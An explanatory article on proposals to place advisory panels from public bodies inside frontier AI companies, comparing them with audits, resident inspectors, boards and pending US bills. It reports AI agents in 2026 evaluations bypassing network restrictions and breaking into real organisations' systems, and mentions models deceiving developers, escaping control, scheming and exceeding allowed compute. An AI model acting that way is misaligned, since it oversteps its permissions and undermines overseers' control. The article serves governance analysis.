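# Embedded panels of public representatives inside AI companies

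## What is an embedded panel, and what problem is it meant to solve?

An embedded panel is a standing group of representatives of public bodies who work inside an artificial intelligence (AI) company and advise it, with access to its staff and records. A public body is an institution that acts for the public under law, such as a regulator, a government safety institute, a parliament's research office or a public university. Panels would work inside frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The panel is a proposal, but it resembles older arrangements in banking and nuclear power, where officials work on the premises of the firms they oversee.

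Panel members would advise the company on what research it pursues, how it holds itself to account, and what its systems can do, including systems the public has never used. For example, if a model in training became much better at finding software flaws, a member from a public cybersecurity agency could tell the company how long hospitals and utilities would need to fix their systems before the model is released.

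On research, the panel would advise the company on which projects to choose and how to divide staff and computing power between making models more capable and making them safe. In *How to design an AI ethics board*, Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023) describe a similar task for the ethics committees that companies set up themselves. Such a committee could press for more safety research and caution against advancing capabilities faster than safety measures.

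*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) argues that every developer should state who can halt a training run or an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks on its own), and which named person is accountable for a decision to go ahead. It proposes that companies write a record of each consequential decision before acting on it. The record would show who supplied the evidence, who challenged the decision and what they said, who decided, and whether anyone could still reverse it. The company would later add what happened afterwards. Panel members with access to these records could notice, for example, that objections were regularly recorded only after a decision had been made, too late to change it.

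### What outsiders do not know

The case for a panel starts from an information asymmetry, in which one party knows things that matter to another party who cannot observe them. Developers know what data they used for training, what safety problems came up during development and how their models performed on internal tests. Much of this stays undisclosed, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, so policymakers sometimes lack evidence they need for their decisions. Companies withhold details of their training data partly to protect intellectual property and the security of their models.

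*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) observed that people outside an AI developer often could not tell whether its conduct matched its published principles, and could not hold it to account when it didn't. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) found that most outside assessments still relied on public information and publicly available products. It also argued that publishing more would not be enough, because many of the relevant details are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret. If that is right, some outsiders need access to confidential information. The 2026 paper would give that access to private auditors, while an embedded panel would give it to people who answer to public institutions.

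The timing of outside tests widens the gap. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside evaluators have mostly tested models shortly before release and through external interfaces. In these tests, evaluators send tasks to the model over a remote connection and study its output. This can teach them a good deal about the model but much less about the company around it: which employees and other AI systems use the model, what permissions it has on the company's network, and whether anyone would notice if it misbehaved.

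*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) traces this emphasis on release to the regulation of ordinary products. Product rules are based on the assumptions that a firm develops a product before selling it and that the danger begins with outside use, so legal duties attach when the product enters the market. Those assumptions hold poorly for frontier AI, because a model can do a great deal of work before any customer uses it.

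### Internal deployment

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines internal deployment as making an AI system available only to the organisation that developed it. This often happens before the system is released to the public. Kwon and Casper distinguish internal deployment from development because an internally deployed system is already performing tasks and producing value within the company. The practice is well established. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it, and by January 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had reported that AI generated about 90 per cent of the company's internal code.

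The model a company uses internally can differ from the one it later releases to customers. Staff sometimes work with "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, because refusals get in the way of research. Internal models may also have permissions that no customer's chatbot would have, such as permission to read proprietary code, launch training runs or direct other AI systems. Stix and colleagues compared internal and external safeguards in 2025, but called parts of their account speculative because companies had published so little about the subject.

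Systems that only employees use also escape the scrutiny that users, researchers and journalists give a public product, whatever the company chooses to disclose. Kwon and Casper point out that regulators need information to know what to oversee, but only oversight could compel companies to provide it. Internal systems also change continuously, without the fixed versions that customers demand, so an assessment from March may describe a system that no longer exists in May. And because developers use these systems to build the next generation, internal choices shape what the public eventually gets.

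In 2026, a largely theoretical worry became a practical one. Between May and July, agents in OpenAI's internal training and cybersecurity evaluations bypassed network restrictions and compromised parts of OpenAI's systems and those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that engineers saw some of the unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of its own evaluations and found three incidents, later four, in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems.

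These cases show that serious harm can occur long before or after any release date. They are weaker evidence that a panel would have prevented it. OpenAI's engineers had better access and more technical knowledge than most panel members would have, yet they misjudged what they saw. A panel would more likely have helped by asking about the odd traffic in May and pressing for an answer, if someone had told its members about it.

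*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) sorts the relevant information into capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance. The paper is about documents that a company publishes or sends privately to a regulator. Panel members could use the same list, with research plans added, to decide what they need to ask for.

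### The three parts of accountability

Supporters of outside oversight often say that it would make AI companies accountable, but testing that claim requires a definition of accountability. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the political scientist Mark Bovens defines it as a relationship between an actor and a forum, which may be a parliament, a court, a superior or a journalist. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may then face consequences.

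Scholars have disputed whether the definition of accountability should include consequences. Bovens argues that it should, because only the possibility of a sanction separates being held to account from providing information without commitment. He counts fines, vetoes, resignations and damage to a reputation as consequences, and someone other than the forum may impose them. For example, an ombudsman usually cannot punish an agency, but exposes the fault, and parliament then puts pressure on the minister.

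An advisory panel is best at questioning the company. Members who work in the building can return the next day if an answer did not satisfy them, or compare a manager's account with the records and with what engineers tell them. The panel's terms determine whether the company must also explain itself to the panel. Bovens requires that the actor feel obliged to come forward, but he accepts obligations that an organisation imposes on itself, such as a voluntary audit, so a company could create this duty by contract. The duty would mean little if executives could cancel the panel's access whenever a question became awkward.

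The panel cannot levy a fine or delay a release, and the company may decline its advice. Rosenbacke and colleagues call this answerability, meaning that someone has to explain, but the explanation need not lead to correction, remedy or sanction. To achieve accountability, a panel would have to rely on others to impose consequences, much as an ombudsman does. Its members might report to a regulator with legal powers, to a legislature or to the company's directors. Charnock and colleagues recommend a similar process for independent evaluators, in which serious unresolved concerns go to the company's board or another oversight body and, if those mechanisms fail, to a government body.

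A panel's influence therefore depends heavily on its confidentiality rules. If members may not tell anyone outside the company what they have seen, they cannot create outside pressure, and the panel amounts to a consultation exercise with good access. The right to take a grave concern back to the institutions that sent them gives members some leverage even if they never use it, because executives know that they could.

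Some of a panel's work also falls outside accountability as Bovens defines it. In his sense, accountability concerns past conduct, while taking part in a decision beforehand counts as consultation or participation, as when a panel advises on next year's research. Such advice may be useful, perhaps more useful than a review after the fact, but a company does not account for its conduct by listening to it.

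### How a panel differs from its neighbours

Several existing arrangements resemble an embedded panel, and public debate easily runs them together. The table gives the usual form of each.

| Arrangement | Who appoints | What they may see | Do they stay? | Can they stop anything? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded panel | Public bodies | Staff and records, on agreed terms | Yes | No, they advise |
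| Audit | Usually the company, by contract | Non-public records, systems and staff within the audit's scope | Usually for one engagement at a time | No, they report findings |
| Third-party evaluator | Usually the company, by agreement | Usually a model; internal systems too if on site | Usually not | No |
| Resident inspector | A regulator | The site, its records and its daily work | Yes, full-time | Through the regulator's legal powers |
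| Seat on the board of directors | Usually shareholders | Mostly what management supplies | For a term, often part-time | Yes, with a majority of the board |
| Company ethics board | Usually the company, at least at first | What the company shares | Usually part-time | Rarely |

Brundage and colleagues define a frontier AI audit as verifying a developer's safety and security claims and evaluating its systems and practices against relevant standards. Auditors give a conclusion and state how much confidence it deserves. The proposal has four levels of assurance, but the upper two are not yet feasible. Members of an embedded panel can say that a research plan looks unwise even where no standard or rule covers it. But their advice is private, so an investor or a hospital can't rely on it as they could on an auditor's published conclusion.

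Third-party evaluators belong to organisations outside both company and government. Most work remotely, but in a newer form called an embedded assessment, which can be confused with an embedded panel, they receive access like that of employees, typically in the developer's offices. Charnock and colleagues recommend that such assessments run continuously and that evaluators publish detailed reports at least every quarter. Evaluators may therefore stay long-term, as panel members do, but their task is to investigate defined matters, such as whether the monitoring of internal agents catches harmful behaviour, and report what they find. Panel members come from public institutions and join discussions about what the company should do.

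Resident inspectors are physically the closest match to an embedded panel. Each American nuclear power plant has at least two, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on NRC Resident Inspectors Program*. They have offices on site, and every day they visit control rooms, read operators' logbooks and watch staff at work. Federal rules require the plant to give them what the Commission calls "unfettered access". But inspectors carry out supervision, which Wills, in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, describes as wide powers to gather information combined with discretion to act on it, from giving informal guidance to delaying a product. Panel members would have some of the information but no power to act on it.

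A company director is in nearly the opposite position. The board sets strategic priorities and can replace senior executives, so management cannot simply set its decisions aside. But many directors work part-time and rely on management for information, as Schuett and colleagues point out. Directors also owe legal duties to the company, which a representative of a regulator or a parliament would find hard to combine with duties to the public. Panel members would see more of the daily work than most directors do, but would have no vote on it.

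An embedded panel is advisory, and so are most company ethics boards. The exception is the Oversight Board that Meta created for Facebook and Instagram, which can overturn the company's decisions on individual pieces of content, though its wider recommendations do not bind Meta. The company picked many of the first members, and the board now recruits its own, according to a founding member's account in Just Security's *AI Needs Accountability. We Can't Rely on Companies and Governments Alone* (2026). According to Schuett and colleagues, an ethics board made up of employees gets information easily and understands how the company works, but senior management can disband it. An external board is more independent but slower to learn what is going on. An embedded panel would try to combine an internal board's knowledge of the company with members whom the company neither chooses nor employs.

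## Who has proposed putting public representatives inside AI companies?

Several published plans come close to an embedded panel, and most of them are American. By December 2026, members of the US Congress had proposed three substantial bills on frontier AI, each of which would create a system of outside evaluations. One would send government staff into companies, while the other two would rely on private organisations. Researchers have also proposed a board that companies would set up themselves, and a market in which companies would buy audits. An advisory panel drawn from public bodies is a different proposal, though it has something in common with all of these.

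### A board inside the company

Stix and colleagues recommend that each developer create an Internal Deployment Overseeing Board and an Internal Deployment Team. The two bodies would supervise decisions to use a new AI system within the company and would enforce the company's rules on its use, through technical monitoring and human review.

Some of those rules would come from the developer's frontier safety policy, which sets out how it tests for dangerous capabilities and responds to any it finds. The policy would have to cover internal use explicitly. Before employees began using a new system, the developer would test it for scheming, or covertly pursuing goals that its developers did not intend. A separate usage policy would specify who could use the system and under what conditions. Access would depend on what people needed for their work and possibly on a security clearance.

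In this plan, government agencies mostly receive information. Before deploying a system internally, a developer would write a system card, a document describing the system's capabilities, test results and safeguards. It would share the critical parts with cleared employees and relevant agencies. Companies and governments would also agree on emergency procedures for threats that got past the other safeguards. Agencies would learn far more about internal systems than they usually do, but they would depend on the company's written account.

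A developer could change that by reserving board seats for people from public bodies. The board would then closely resemble an embedded panel, except that its members would share in the decisions. An official who voted to let employees use a model has a reason to defend that vote if things go badly, and the official's own agency may have to investigate. Panel members who only advise can criticise a decision more freely afterwards, but the company can more easily ignore their advice when making it.

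Stix and colleagues addressed their recommendations to companies because their paper was narrow in scope, and did not argue that companies are the best place to intervene. They also suggested a bargain in which developers would be open about their internal systems and governments would offer access to energy and better security in return. Such a bargain could help a panel survive, since a developer that removed the panel would risk losing those benefits.

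### Government evaluators inside the company

The Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Act, or SAFE AI Act, comes closest to putting public representatives inside AI companies. Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, published an outline on 19 November 2026. According to a news release carried by Targeted News Service, they released a discussion draft on 2 December. Sponsors circulate a discussion draft for comment before they introduce a bill.

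*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a draft that would embed government evaluators in AI companies. The evaluators would test models before the companies deployed them internally or released them to the public.

The evaluators would have a narrower job than a panel, because they would only test models. But they would work for the government, so they would not need their own veto to keep the company from simply ignoring their findings. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Secretary of Commerce could block the release of a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

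The draft would also give new powers over the speed of AI development to CAISSI, the US Commerce Department centre that assesses frontier models (earlier sources call it CAISI). A panel could only recommend that a company slow down, but CAISSI could make companies set and "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", or limit what goes into developing a model. It could also require a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that the centre could in effect ban fully automated AI research.

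Enforcing limits on the growth of capabilities would give resident evaluators plenty to do. They would have to measure how quickly a model was improving while the company was still developing it, because a test shortly before release would come too late.

Evaluators with this much authority behind them would probably get prompt answers, but the answers might be guarded. The draft would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, and its sponsors also plan civil penalties for violations. An engineer who saw a model behave oddly might talk to a lawyer before telling a government evaluator. The engineer would have less to fear from a panel with no power over releases, though the difference shrinks if the panel can take serious concerns to a regulator.

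The sponsors have said little publicly about the evaluators. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), stressed safety frameworks, incident reporting and emergency powers, and did not mention government staff inside companies. Maloy spoke only of "an outside set of eyes" to check the companies' work. Beyer said the three were still seeking advice on the text, so the arrangement may change before they introduce a bill.

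The Commerce Secretary would almost immediately gain emergency powers to halt a model, but most of the act's other measures would take effect only after 18 months. If Congress passed it in January 2027, they would begin in July 2028. A company and a public body could set up an advisory panel much sooner if both wanted one.

### Private verifiers with a government licence

The FRONTIER Act would have private organisations check developers. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it in the House of Representatives in July 2026 (Washington Examiner, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) lists it as H.R. 9925.

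The bill introduced in July sorts developers into three tiers. The table is based on the Canary Institute's commentary *Congress moves at tech pace* (2026), which welcomes the bill but lists many gaps in it.

| Tier | Threshold | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Trains a model using more than 10^26 computing operations | Transparency reports and incident reports |
| Large | $50 million in revenue plus $1 billion in AI development spending over 36 months | Also a published safety framework, registration and a yearly independent audit |
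| Very large | $5 billion in revenue plus $10 billion in AI development spending | Also ongoing assessment by a licensed verifier |

Only the top tier, which the Canary Institute estimates at roughly five companies, would need a lasting relationship with outsiders. Each would retain an independent verification organisation, a private body licensed to assess developers. If the verifier found a danger serious enough for emergency action, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Commerce Department.

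The Secretary of Commerce could then suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use after a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk. The bill sets the threshold for catastrophe at 50 or more deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, and the Secretary could renew it only with a fresh finding. A company that disobeyed would face fines of up to $10 million a day for each violation, and wilful violations would be crimes.

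Developers in all three tiers would have to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, including some that harmed nobody. Reportable incidents would include theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, and a model escaping its developer's control. The Canary Institute interprets escape as covering any model that breaks out of its test environment. Under that interpretation, the 2026 intrusions by OpenAI's agents would have qualified, though OpenAI could have reported them only after recognising them.

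The July bill gives the Commerce Department no power to issue subpoenas or demand documents, so the department would know only what developers and verifiers chose or had to report. Panel members could at least question the engineers directly, though they too would need the company's cooperation.

Trahan has since revised the bill. The July version would have overridden state laws on transparency, audits and incident reporting, but the new one leaves stronger state laws in place. Hashim and colleagues describe the revised bill as the least prescriptive of the three federal proposals, with no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte has not formally joined it, though they report that he and Trahan are still talking.

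Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act also relies on independent verification organisations, but it would require a developer to obtain approval before releasing an advanced model, so the verifiers' assessments would matter a great deal to the company. Hashim and colleagues say this licensing system would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. But approval at release does not by itself cover the months before release when a company may be using the model internally.

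In early December 2026, Schiff's bill was new and none of the three proposals had become law. The House had been slow with AI legislation generally. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of those bills had reached the House floor.

### Why private verifiers?

Supporters of private verification argue that government would struggle to keep up with the technology. Andrew Freedman is the chief executive of Fathom, an organisation that backs the FRONTIER Act. In a statement collected by Capitol Releases, he said that writing perfect rules and leaving them unchanged would fail. He wants a competitive market of verifiers who answer for real-world results.

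An opinion article in the Washington Examiner, *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, defends the same approach, as proposed in an earlier draft by Obernolte and Trahan. It argues that the government cannot simply pay CAISSI to run the necessary tests, because they do not exist yet. People can learn a lot by probing a model, but nobody knows how much testing is enough to call it safe. Under that draft, verifiers would monitor risks continuously and report to CAISSI at least twice a year. If a verifier found a product too dangerous to release, a state or federal attorney general could ask a court to block it.

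The lack of settled tests weakens the case for private verifiers too. An agency that cannot tell whether a model is safe will also struggle to tell whether a verifier has done a good job. Competition could then reward the verifier that is quickest or easiest to work with. To judge verifiers, the government would need some experts of its own who had seen how frontier models behave. Spending time inside a developer is one way to gain that experience.

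The market for verifiers would also be small. If about five companies must retain a verifier for ongoing assessment, a verifier that loses one of them may lose much of its income. The drafters of the FRONTIER Act seem to have anticipated a similar problem, because the July bill requires the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, to report every year on whether the auditors remain independent of the developers. Members of an embedded panel would be paid by public bodies, so they would not depend on a developer's fees.

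Public bodies have funding problems too. The earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISSI, according to a commentary by the legal research organisation LawAI. The July version of the FRONTIER Act appropriated nothing for the new office meant to run the system. A panel would be cheaper than a national regulator, but its members would have to understand frontier research well enough to give useful input, and people with that knowledge can earn far more at the companies.

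Private verifiers could also work on a developer's premises. California lawmakers want to station independent safety auditors inside the companies that build the most advanced models, according to PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026). Such a rule could coexist with any of the three federal proposals, since none would override stronger state laws. Without waiting for Congress, the White House's SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors.

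Another California bill, SB 27, would place strict limits on AI development without relying mainly on people inside the companies. The bill, introduced on 7 December, would limit the share of computing power that companies spend on AI research and development, and would delay the use of new models for that research (Mowshowitz, 2026, *RTFB*). But a limit on how a company uses its computers is hard to enforce from a distance, because somebody would have to check what the computers were doing.

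### Joint standards and a market for audits

*Governance at a Crossroads*, a Harvard Kennedy School working paper by Carvão, Ancheva and colleagues (2025), proposes the Dynamic Governance Model, a cooperative system outside ordinary regulation. A partnership between government and industry would set standards for evaluating AI systems, and auditors would compete to check companies' compliance. Existing ways of dealing with harm after it occurs would remain in place.

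The proposal draws on interviews with industry leaders and people in Congress and on an analysis of 150 AI bills. Carvão and colleagues hope it would give companies clear, predictable expectations while letting the standards change with the technology. It would appeal to people who want public involvement without a new bureaucracy, since the government would help write the standards and leave much of the checking to the market.

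Public officials and developers would also talk under this approach, but mostly about rules for the whole industry. A developer is unlikely to describe an unreleased model in a meeting where competitors are helping to write the standards. A panel inside one company could discuss that model in confidence. But the panel's advice would help only that company, unlike a standard, which applies to every company that adopts it.

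Carvão and colleagues illustrate their model with the energy efficiency of data centres. An auditor can measure a data centre's electricity use and compare it with a target. It is much harder to write a target for whether an AI model might deceive its developers, or whether a company has taken a safety researcher's objection seriously. Carvão and colleagues' model seems best suited to questions where people already agree on what to measure, and they do not yet agree on that for many of the hardest questions about frontier AI.

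### Visiting or resident, advisory or binding

The proposals differ in how long outsiders stay and in what happens when a company disagrees with them. The table shows where each one falls on two scales, from visiting to resident and from advisory to binding.

| Proposal | Who does the work | Visiting or resident | Advisory or binding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded panel | Representatives of public bodies | Resident | Advisory |
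| Internal deployment board | People the company appoints | Resident | Binding within the company, while the company keeps the board |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators | Resident | Binding, through the Commerce Department |
| FRONTIER Act | Private auditors and licensed verifiers | Yearly visits for large developers, ongoing assessment for the largest | Mostly reporting, with binding emergency orders |
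| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Nearer to visiting | Binding, because release needs approval |
| Dynamic Governance Model | Competing auditors | Nearer to visiting | Nearer to advisory |

Some of these positions are approximate. For example, ongoing assessment under the FRONTIER Act could mean a verifier working in the company's offices or one studying the company's data from elsewhere. The SAFE AI Act and an embedded panel are close together on the first scale but far apart on the second. The supervisors Wills proposes would be placed near the SAFE AI Act's evaluators, since they too could act on what they learned.

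An advisory panel could work alongside a binding law such as the FRONTIER Act. It could discuss research plans that fall outside the verifiers' audits and help the Commerce Department understand an incident report, though its members would need permission to share what they knew. A legislature could also begin with an advisory panel and add powers later. Proposals can gain stronger powers quickly. Obernolte and Trahan added the Commerce Secretary's power to suspend models in the seven weeks between their first draft and the July bill.

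The Canary Institute cites the Cyber Safety Review Board, which the US government created in 2022 to investigate serious cyber incidents. The board had no subpoena power, and its authority came from an executive order, but its 2024 investigation of an intrusion into Microsoft's Exchange email service identified specific failures and led to changes. In January 2025, while the board was investigating a breach of American telecommunications companies, its parent department dissolved it by memo. By contrast, the National Transportation Safety Board, which Congress established in law, has investigated accidents for about sixty years under governments of both parties. The cyber board's record suggests that an advisory body can do useful work without formal powers, but also that an official can end it in the middle of an investigation if no law protects it.

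## How would a panel be set up, and what law would bind it?

A company could end an advisory panel as abruptly as an official dissolved the Cyber Safety Review Board, unless the panel's founding document made that difficult. That document could be a contract between the company and several public bodies, or a law requiring companies to host panels.

A contract would be quicker to put in place than a statute and easier to revise. It can even make an outside board's decisions legally binding, according to Schuett and colleagues, though the worst legal consequence for a company that ignored them would be liability under the contract. For an advisory panel, the contract would need to bind the company to other promises: giving the panel access to people and records, replying in writing to its advice, and giving notice before ending the arrangement. With a notice period of a year, for example,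 a company could not lawfully dismiss the panel just before a contentious release. A statute would also bind reluctant companies, but in the United States it would raise constitutional questions about inspection.

### Choosing the members

The institutions that send members determine much of what the panel knows, how freely employees talk to it and where a warning goes.

| Sending body | What its members would bring | Main drawback |
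|---|---|---|
| Regulator | A direct route to enforcement | Employees may be guarded |
| Government safety institute | Experience of testing frontier models | May be close to the government of the day |
| Parliament's research office | A duty to inform legislators of all parties | Few specialists in frontier AI |
| Public university | Technical depth and a habit of open criticism | Members may want research money or jobs from developers |

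A panel drawn from several of these bodies would be harder for any one of them to control. That matters in the United States, where CAISSI would be an obvious source of members. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that CAISSI staff had recently begun giving informal reports to a White House office, although CAISSI is an independent division of the Commerce Department. If CAISSI alone supplied the members, a company might fear that its secrets would reach political staff, and the public might wonder whether politics had shaped the advice.

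Companies usually appoint the first members of their ethics boards through either the directors or a special formation committee. Schuett and colleagues lean towards a committee, because choosing well takes time and expertise, and a bad choice can threaten the whole board. For an embedded panel, each public body could nominate candidates, and a joint committee could check their skills, financial interests and security clearance. The company could object to a nominee who owned shares in a competitor, but not on the grounds that a nominee had criticised it, since that power would in effect let it choose its own critics.

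*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) sketches a more formal model, a hypothetical American regulator for AI security. The president would appoint the five members of its board, and the Senate would confirm them. The board would oversee the regulator's main decisions and would not sit inside a company. Appointing panel members the same way would give them status, but seats could stay vacant for months, and each new administration would want its own people.

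Removing members needs as much care as appointing them. Schuett and colleagues would allow a board member to be removed only by a special majority and for a special reason, such as breaking the board's code of conduct, and never because of the member's substantive decisions. A panel complicates this because its members have employers elsewhere, such as a university or agency, that can recall them. The founding document could require the employer to give written reasons and send a replacement within, say, a month, so that the seat would not stay empty. Members would also serve fixed terms and rotate between posts, to protect their independence. At Meta's Oversight Board, a term lasts three years and a member can serve up to three terms.

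### How many people, and which skills?

Most ethics boards have between 10 and 20 members, according to Schuett and colleagues. Larger boards can take on more cases and include more kinds of people, but they find it harder to agree, and there may not be enough qualified candidates. An embedded panel faces a tighter limit on size because its members need desks, clearances and a lot of engineers' time. If five frontier developers each hosted a panel, public bodies would have to find 35 people for panels of seven, or 100 for panels of 20.

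Staffing on that scale is hard for a government. Mitch and colleagues report that the American office that enforces health privacy rules had only 60 investigators at one point, after its investigative staff shrank by 30 per cent between 2010 and 2023 while complaints and incidents rose. But that office oversees a vast number of organisations, whereas frontier AI has few developers, which allows more direct contact with each.

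For *Investigating Algorithm Review Boards for Organizational Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2024), Hadley, Blatecky and Comfort interviewed 17 practitioners and gathered details of eight working review boards. One health organisation's board always included a regulatory expert, a biostatistician and an operational leader, and called in others when a case required them. Some boards with 12 or more members assigned individual reviews to groups of three or four. A panel could copy both practices, with a small resident core and a list of cleared specialists in fields such as biosecurity.

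The panel's core members would need to include someone who can tell a good model evaluation from a poor one, someone who knows computer security, and someone who has investigated accidents or failures in large organisations. A lawyer would also be useful, at least to advise the others on what they may disclose. Seniority especially helps an advisory panel, because executives can ignore its advice but are less likely to do so when it comes from senior people. But senior people are harder to recruit, and junior staff often do the actual work.

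Panel membership would have to be the main job for at least the core members, because they are supposed to know the company well enough to notice a change. None of the external ethics boards that Schuett and colleagues examined seemed to require full-time work, and one held only two official meetings a year. Volunteers are a poor substitute for full-time members. Five of the eight boards that Hadley and colleagues studied relied on volunteers, and one interviewee had trouble getting timely contributions because members put their main jobs first.

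### Money

Schuett and colleagues warn that a company that funds its ethics board directly can use the money as leverage. Meta tried to avoid this by paying into a trust several years in advance. The trust funds Meta's Oversight Board, which has an annual budget of $20 million and whose members reportedly earn six-figure sums. Schuett and colleagues thought state funding implausible for a company's ethics board, but the state is the natural funder for a panel of public employees.

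If legislators wanted companies to bear the cost, they could charge every frontier developer a levy and pay the panels from a common fund. A developer then could not punish a critical panel by cutting its budget. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes an independent body to accredit and fund evaluators, on the grounds that companies now either run their own safety tests or choose who runs them.

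Anthropic has shown members of Congress a draft bill that would let developers pay their own evaluators directly, provided the payment did not depend on the results, according to Politico's reporting as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Such a rule would stop a company from paying more for a favourable finding, but the company could still hire a different evaluator the next year.

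### Whom should the panel report to?

A chief executive can act on advice quickly, but may have made the decision that the panel is criticising. Directors can overrule the chief executive, so Schuett and colleagues favour a direct channel to the board, ideally to a committee that deals with risk. The channel is only useful if directors understand the risks and care about them.

Written advice to directors also has a legal effect. Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, where shareholders can sue directors who consciously ignore signs of serious trouble. Such cases are hard to win, but a dated warning in the minutes makes it difficult for a director to claim not to have known.

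If the panel reported mainly to its members' home institutions, the company would take it more seriously but share less information with it. A workable compromise would be for the panel to send routine advice to the executive in charge of the matter, with a copy to the board's risk committee. Members would take concerns outside the company only if they were serious or had gone unanswered, under rules that everyone had read beforehand.

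### What members would need to see

The panel's three subjects call for different records.

| Subject | What members would need | What could usually stay closed |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Test results before release and before internal use, failed tests, the test methods, and a chance to try the model | Model weights and most source code |
| Research | Plans, budgets for staff and computing power, and the conditions for starting or stopping a project | Training algorithms and exact settings |
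| Accountability | Incident logs, near misses, staff concerns, exceptions to safety rules and records of decisions | Customers' data, unrelated personnel files and legal advice |

The timing of the information a panel receives matters as much as its content. If test results arrive the night before a release, the panel has no time to give advice, and a research plan is easiest to change before anyone has reserved computers for it. Several practitioners interviewed by Hadley and colleagues stressed that review boards should take part from the planning stage, and some boards examined a project at several points during development.

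*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) proposes three levels of access for people who test models. At the lowest level, testers can send the model requests and read its answers (black-box access), and they receive minimal information about it. The middle level adds partial access to the model's workings (grey-box access) and substantial information. At the highest level, testers can examine the model's internals (white-box access) and receive comprehensive information.

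These levels increase access to the model and information about its background together, which suits a laboratory test better than a panel. A panel could do much of its work with the lowest level of access to the model and the highest level of information about it. Members rarely need to study weights, but they need to know, for example, that a test failed twice before it succeeded. A panel would depend mainly on what Brundage and colleagues call "outside-the-box" access, which covers such things as documentation, logs, training details and organisational records.

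Internal auditors, who check a company's controls from within, set a higher standard for access. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) notes that their profession expects unrestricted access to records, systems and staff. But it warns that wider access to weights or training pipelines creates risks, including catastrophic misuse. It sorts the information auditors need into structural, procedural, operational and technical types. For a panel, these might mean who is in charge of a safety decision, what the rules require, what people did in practice, and how the model performed. Only the technical information comes close to the company's most valuable secrets.

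Some company secrets will still matter to the panel. For example, if researchers adopt a training method that makes a model's written reasoning harder for people to follow, the panel needs to know that monitoring may get worse, but it doesn't need the algorithm. An engineer could explain the effect in person, or one member with a suitable clearance could read the details in a secure room and tell the others what they mean for safety. If the company refuses a request, it should record the refusal and the reason, and the directors' risk committee should be able to overrule the refusal.

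A panel with a formal right to information may still be misinformed. Schuett and colleagues observe that a company may withhold or overstate facts, deliberately or not, delay its answers, or bury the important point in a long document. They advise boards to combine several sources and build relationships with a few trusted employees. Panel members could also attend research meetings as liaisons and compare what they hear with internal auditors' findings.

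Employees might bring concerns directly to the panel. Schuett and colleagues suggest this role for ethics boards, but call it delicate because a careless response could make matters worse. At least one member should know how to protect a whistleblower, and everyone should know in advance whether the panel can withhold an employee's name from management.

Even a panel with good access can do harm, because safety teams may check their own work less thoroughly if they assume the panel will catch mistakes. Panel members would have to make clear which results they had examined and which they had only heard about.

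### One piece of advice, from question to publication

In a hypothetical case, a developer wants its newest internal model to start training runs without human approval. A panel member hears of the plan at a research meeting and asks in writing who could stop a run, and how quickly. Under the contract, the company has five working days to answer. The member also searches the incident log and finds that an earlier model twice used more computing power than its instructions allowed.

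The panel can meet that week because its rules let members call a meeting themselves. Schuett and colleagues point out that a board which only the company can convene may be unable to respond to an emergency, and that requiring near-unanimity makes a board more likely to do nothing. The panel therefore decides by simple majority and records dissent. It advises the company to keep human approval for large runs until the monitoring system has passed a specified test. In its advice, the panel sets out the evidence, says how urgent the matter is and names the result that would change its mind.

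The company must now either follow the advice or give reasons for refusing, a rule known as "comply or explain". British listed companies have worked under a similar rule since the 1990s, when a committee led by Adrian Cadbury reported on corporate governance. They may depart from the national governance code if they tell shareholders where and why. Similarly, the US Secretary of Transportation has 90 days to accept all or part of a recommendation from the National Transportation Safety Board, or to refuse with reasons.

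Ninety days would be far too long for a frontier developer to take to reply to the panel. Two weeks might be reasonable for most advice and two days for an urgent warning. The company could still go ahead while writing its reply, so the contract might require a short pause in the most serious cases. Some companies would refuse this because it would give the panel a small power of delay.

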